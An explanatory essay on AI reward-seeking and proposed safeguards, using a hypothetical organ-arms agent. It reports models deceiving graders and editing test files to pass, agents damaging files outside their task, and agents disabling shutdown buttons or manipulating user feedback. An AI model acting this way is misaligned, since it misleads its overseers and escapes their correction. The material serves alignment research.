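The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The large change was in the other copy, which became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership preferred a finished task. This showed that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports, gave a similar pattern.

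In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking case, the model understood what its developers wanted and did something else. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The case is directly relevant to the objection that a capable system would understand what its developers meant.

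To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Training by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taught two models to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. For one choice of coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The method was less successful with a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

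The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later snapshots had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. They also caution that the extra training produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. The run left out safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

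The results count against the view that models never come to aim at reward. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because the models tried to satisfy the grader and did not tamper with it. They also don't establish Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which concerns far more capable agents that take control of their reward.

The study also does not show why the models favoured the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining that would change some other goal, and the definition of reward-seeking covers both. Researchers could try to separate the two by convincing a model that a grader would still score its work but that nobody would use the scores to retrain it. A model that only wanted to avoid retraining would then have no reason to please the grader, but one that valued approval for its own sake would keep trying.

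## Rewards designed not to be taken literally

If training can produce an agent that pursues its reward or its grader's approval, designers need a reward that does limited harm even when an agent pursues it hard. They are unlikely to write a perfect one, so researchers have looked for other protections. An agent might learn what people want, stay unsure of it, stop short of maximizing its reward, leave the rest of the world alone or accept corrections. Each would stop the arms agent in some circumstances but not others.

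### Learning the reward from human judgements

The designers could avoid writing a reward at all. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, trains the agent on it, and then asks about pairs of clips where it is most uncertain. A common way to fit such a reward is to assume that people choose more reliably when the gap between two clips is large:

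chance of picking clip A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the learned reward puts A 3 points above B, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 95% of the time. If they keep picking B, the program changes the rewards until its predictions improve.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

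The transplant programme's staff could compare clips in the same way. If one clip showed the agent writing to a donor registry and another showed it paying a gang to attack someone, they would pick the first. The learned reward would then penalise violence, even though nobody had written a term for injuries.

But the staff can judge only what they see. OpenAI used this method to train the simulated hand that won approval by hovering between the camera and the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. As with a patch to a written reward, somebody had to notice the trick first. The arms agent could win approval with clips of donors signing consent forms while dealers supplied most of its arms off camera. More comparisons would not help, because the staff would already be judging each clip correctly.

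Developers now train language models on human ratings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that this training has another weakness, in that it does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about the user's goals. People rate single responses, and a model that asks a clarifying question or hedges may get a lower rating than one that guesses confidently.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent that stays uncertain about what its designer wants can treat its reward as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't penalise lava. A robot that maximises this reward may drive into lava. A more careful robot would notice that Alice designed her reward for places without lava, where a reward that penalised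 lava would have led to the same behaviour, so it can't tell whether she wants it to avoid lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they are thinking of:

chance of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that setting)

The number β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. The agent uses this formula to infer which goals could have led them to write the reward they did.

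Suppose the arms agent considers two readings of its reward. Either any arm counts, or the designers want patients helped and each injury subtracts 100. The designers wrote the reward when the agent could only ask donors, and asking donors is worth 40 on both readings. The written reward isn't evidence for either reading, so an agent that started with even odds still has even odds when it first meets a dealer. It can then average the value of each policy over the two readings.

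| Confidence that any arm counts | Ask donors | Buy arms of unclear origin | Take arms from living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | −1,350 | −122,500 |
| 95% | 40 | 135 | −7,750 |
| 99% | 40 | 267 | 2,450 |

At even odds, taking arms from living people is worth 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.5 × 250,000 = −122,500, so the agent asks donors. At 99% confidence, the same policy is worth 2,450, so the protection fails. The agent starts buying from dealers once its confidence passes about 92%, and starts taking arms by force at about 98%.

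The agent could become that confident by mistake. Suppose it thinks the staff are twice as likely to let a delivery pass without complaint if any arm counts. Starting from even odds, four deliveries without a complaint raise its confidence to 94%, and six raise it to 98.5%. But the staff may have said nothing only because they didn't know where the arms came from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their method with risk-averse planning. One version judges every plan by its worst value on any plausible reading of the reward. Taking arms by force would then be worth −250,000 even if the agent were 99% confident in the literal reading. But this works only if the agent has thought of the reading on which harm matters, and an agent that considers too many readings plausible may do nothing. For example, it would stop writing to donors if it thought the designers might object to letters.

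The tests took place in small simulated grids. In one, the robot avoided lava that the written reward left out. In another, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave different readings for some cells. A literal agent went to cells that only one sensor identified as the target, while the non-literal agent went to a target on which both agreed. The arms agent might similarly look for cases where the storage log and the surgeons' records both showed success.

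### Asking before acting

An agent that is uncertain about its reward can also ask about it. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first. *AssistanceZero* argues that this setup removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on what the person wants, not on the feedback they give.

At 99% confidence, the arms agent expects 2,450 points if it acts without asking. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it has a 99% chance of learning that it can earn 5,000 and a 1% chance of learning that it should settle for 40. Asking therefore yields about 4,950 points on average, so the agent should ask unless doing so would lose it more than about 2,500. The previous protection failed at 99% confidence, but this one works if asking loses the agent few points. The agent could learn from an order to stop in the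 same way, which gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

At 99.99% confidence, though, asking a question is worth only about 25 points. The agent also needs a good model of how people answer. If it thinks a tired employee who clicks "approve" has considered the matter carefully, it will learn the wrong thing.

*AssistanceZero* used reinforcement learning to solve complex assistance games in a simulated environment called MBAG. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same framework to assistants built on language models, which have to decide when to question the user. Their reward is the value of the outcome minus the burden on the user, such as the effort of reading questions and writing answers. The benchmark uses a simulated user, which may be more consistent than a real one. The assistant's internal model of users differs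 from that simulator, as it would from a real person.

### Targets and random choices

The designers could also ask for less. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for having exactly 40 arms and nothing for any other number. It has no reason to collect 5,000, but like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, it can always raise its expected reward slightly by counting again. If it starts out 99% sure that it has 40 arms and each recount removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt, the first recount raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999 and the second to 0.9999.

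A penalty of 0.001 points per recount would stop the agent after one recount, because the first gains 0.009 points and the second would gain only 0.0009. But the agent might avoid the penalty by setting up another program to do the counting. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar objection to satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A threshold of 40 arms also doesn't rule out violence, because the agent could reach it by asking donors, buying from dealers or taking arms by force.

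The post summarises a proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor for an agent called a quantiliser. It would choose a plan for the arms programme in four steps:

1. Start with the plans that people running such a programme might make, weighted by how likely they are to make them.
2. Rank the plans by expected score.
3. Keep the top 1%, measured by weight.
4. Pick one of these at random, according to the weights.

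Suppose one of 100,000 ordinary plans involves taking arms from living people and scores higher than all the others. A maximiser would certainly choose it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1%, which contains 1,000 plans, would choose it with probability 1 in 1,000. Keeping only the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times more likely, because the agent multiplies the weights of the remaining plans by 100 so that they add up to one. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one. A random pick is probably safe, but someone who searches for an extreme apple might end up choosing among only bad ones.

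A hundredfold limit can still be too high when the harm is large. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 250,000 points is an average loss of 250 points, more than six times the value of 40 transplants. If the agent kept the top 10% instead, the chance would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the average loss to 25 points, but the agent would improve less on ordinary plans. To choose the percentage sensibly, the designers need to know how common terrible plans are and how much harm they can do.

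The designers also need a trustworthy collection of plans. If they trained the agent on records from hospitals that quietly used dealers, buying from dealers would count as ordinary. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limit applies to each choice separately. Suppose a dangerous scheme takes three unusual steps, and people take each one 1 time in 1,000. They would take all three about once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser that chose each step separately could take each one 1 time in 10, which would complete the scheme once in a thousand attempts.

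*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee holds if the considerations the reward omits can lower a plan's value by any amount but can raise it only by a limited amount. The arms reward meets this condition for injuries. If omitted benefits could be unlimited, ordinary plans might look acceptable on average only because a few did enormous good that the reward didn't record, and the high-scoring plans might all be harmful.

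Carey also ran three small simulations with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the reward maximiser in all three. But in two of them, a driving task and a pinball game, quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of people, so the designers would have been better off ignoring the reward.

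*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilisers and satisficers as practical protections, because they would limit an agent's planning everywhere and reduce its performance too much. It is more positive about training an agent only on short-term outcomes and on an overseer's approval or rejection of each step. If the arms agent spent ten weeks building contacts with dealers, it would get no credit for the arms they later supplied. It would build a donor registry only if the overseer could see in advance that a registry was useful.

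The DeepMind paper reports that this approach prevented multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including in a programming task where the agent wrote its own tests. Few other protections have been tested on language models. The approach can't stop an agent from gaming a single step, and it rules out good long-term plans that no overseer would recognise as good.

### Penalties for side effects

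Current agents often do what a user wants but cause damage in the process. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) tested this on 150 programming tasks. In one, the agent had to write a script that merged one file into another and could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. It met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. Agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the particular harm the testers were looking for. These figures don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage.

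A penalty for changing anything the task doesn't mention would address this directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a robot leaves every omitted feature unchanged, and its proxy correctly values the features it includes, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain in utility. In their recommender example, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being all start at 1. A system that must leave diversity and well-being unchanged can raise the other two to 7 each, for a total utility of 16, compared with 14.1 without the restriction.

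The restriction can also prevent any improvement. If the system starts with diversity and well-being at 7, and revenue and engagement at 1, users have no attention left, so the system can't improve anything without reducing a protected feature. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also warn that it is hard to make a robot protect features when nobody has a complete list of them.

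One response is to penalise lost possibilities instead of listing features. Relative reachability, for example, penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that would otherwise have been reachable. Taking someone's arms rules out a huge number of situations, such as those where the person plays the piano or holds a cup, so the penalty would be large even if the designers forgot about injuries. Deleting injury reports wouldn't reduce the penalty, as long as the agent calculates it from its own predictions.

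### Rewards for human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make people's ability to achieve their goals the agent's whole objective. The agent doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates the probability that the person could achieve each one:

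power = log₂ (sum of squared probabilities)

Someone who can achieve any of eight goals for certain has a power of 3. Squaring the probabilities of success favours reliability, so two certain options give a power of 1, while four options that each work half the time give a power of 0.

When the formula combines different people's power, it gives extra weight to those with little. In a simplified version that covers a single moment and only certain goals, each person with X achievable goals contributes −1/X to the total. If someone goes from two achievable goals to one, no gain to another person who already has at least two can make up for it.

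Suppose a person with two arms can achieve 1,024 goals, a person with one arm 256, and a person with none 16. The agent considers taking both arms from a healthy person and giving one to each of two patients.

| | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient has one arm at first | −0.009 | −0.064 |
| Each patient has no arms at first | −0.126 | −0.070 |

When the patients already have one arm each, the agent leaves the healthy person alone. This is an improvement on a reward for patients helped, which would have favoured the violent transplants. But when the patients have no arms, the transplants raise the total, so the agent performs them. The full formula also covers the future and what people expect of one another, so widespread fear of the agent might change the result. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent might redistribute power between people.

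The paper also lists other unwelcome effects. If the agent can disable its own pause and destroy buttons, it will usually disable the destroy button, because it can't help anyone once it is destroyed, and leave the pause button working. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. Disabling the buttons is another example of instrumental convergence, here in an agent whose only goal is to empower people. The agent might also mislead people about how others are likely to behave, if false beliefs made them more effective.

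The paper's only experiment used a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing what the person wanted.

An objective that covers only one person can harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence over a simulated grid that also contained a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, in some cases because the assistant moved boxes into the bystander's way. More capable assistants did not always take more influence from the bystander. An arms agent that worked only to empower its patients could treat everyone else as a source of arms. Yang and colleagues did not test an objective that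 adds up everyone's power, so their results show the danger of leaving people out more than a fault in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

### Correcting the reward while the agent works

Designers can also revise a reward as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a series of regular checks, at which a person can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. They first consider the worst case, in which a robot might destroy an enormous amount of one feature for a tiny gain in another, so the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

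The result is better if the robot reduces an omitted feature only when it needs the resources for a rewarded one. At each check, the person chooses a proxy of the features that matter most at that point. In the recommender example, with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, a little extra attention to revenue adds seven times as much utility as the same attention to well-being, so the person is right to reward revenue and engagement at first. Once all four features reach 5, utility peaks at 20, and the person should stop the system or change the proxy. If the robot also leaves omitted features alone between checks, and the person always rewards the features that matter most and least, the process ends at the best possible state.

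This is a theoretical result, and it requires that the world change slowly compared with the time between checks. If the designers review the arms agent every Friday and it can injure 2,500 people by Thursday, they will update the proxy too late to prevent those injuries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy, but the arms agent has a reason to interfere.

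The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a more flexible version, in which a neural network builds the reward from measurements of the world. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network adjusts this combination according to how satisfied the user is. In an interview, Silver applied the idea to the paperclip maximiser. He said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would detect people's distress when it made too many paperclips and change what it was optimising. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

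Steven Byrnes quotes both passages in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and argues that the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes imagines a system that adjusts the weights of 100 measurements, and calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every reward in it would be dangerous, so choosing among them more cleverly would not help.

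His criticism is strongest for an agent that can control its users. A fitness app that can only send reminders can't force anyone to exercise, and the user's complaints would probably improve its reward. Byrnes accepts that developers can often fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He expected this to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model, for example. He thinks it will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Proposals that rely on feedback would need some way to prevent that.

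Byrnes doesn't think designers can avoid the problem by training the agent less thoroughly. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes a dilemma about how closely an agent's desires should fit its reward. An agent whose desires fit too closely exploits every error in the reward. If training stops earlier, the agent may keep some harmless habit, such as writing to donors, but its goals then depend on what it happened to learn first and may generalize badly.

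Byrnes suggests that the agent could instead judge each plan by two ideas, such as "there will be many arms" and "people will remain in control", and choose a plan that does well on both. The second idea has to apply throughout the plan, not just at the end, because otherwise the agent could take control from people for ten years, collect its arms and then hand control back. He describes this as a stripped-down proposal, and the designers would still need to make sure the agent's idea of control matched their own.
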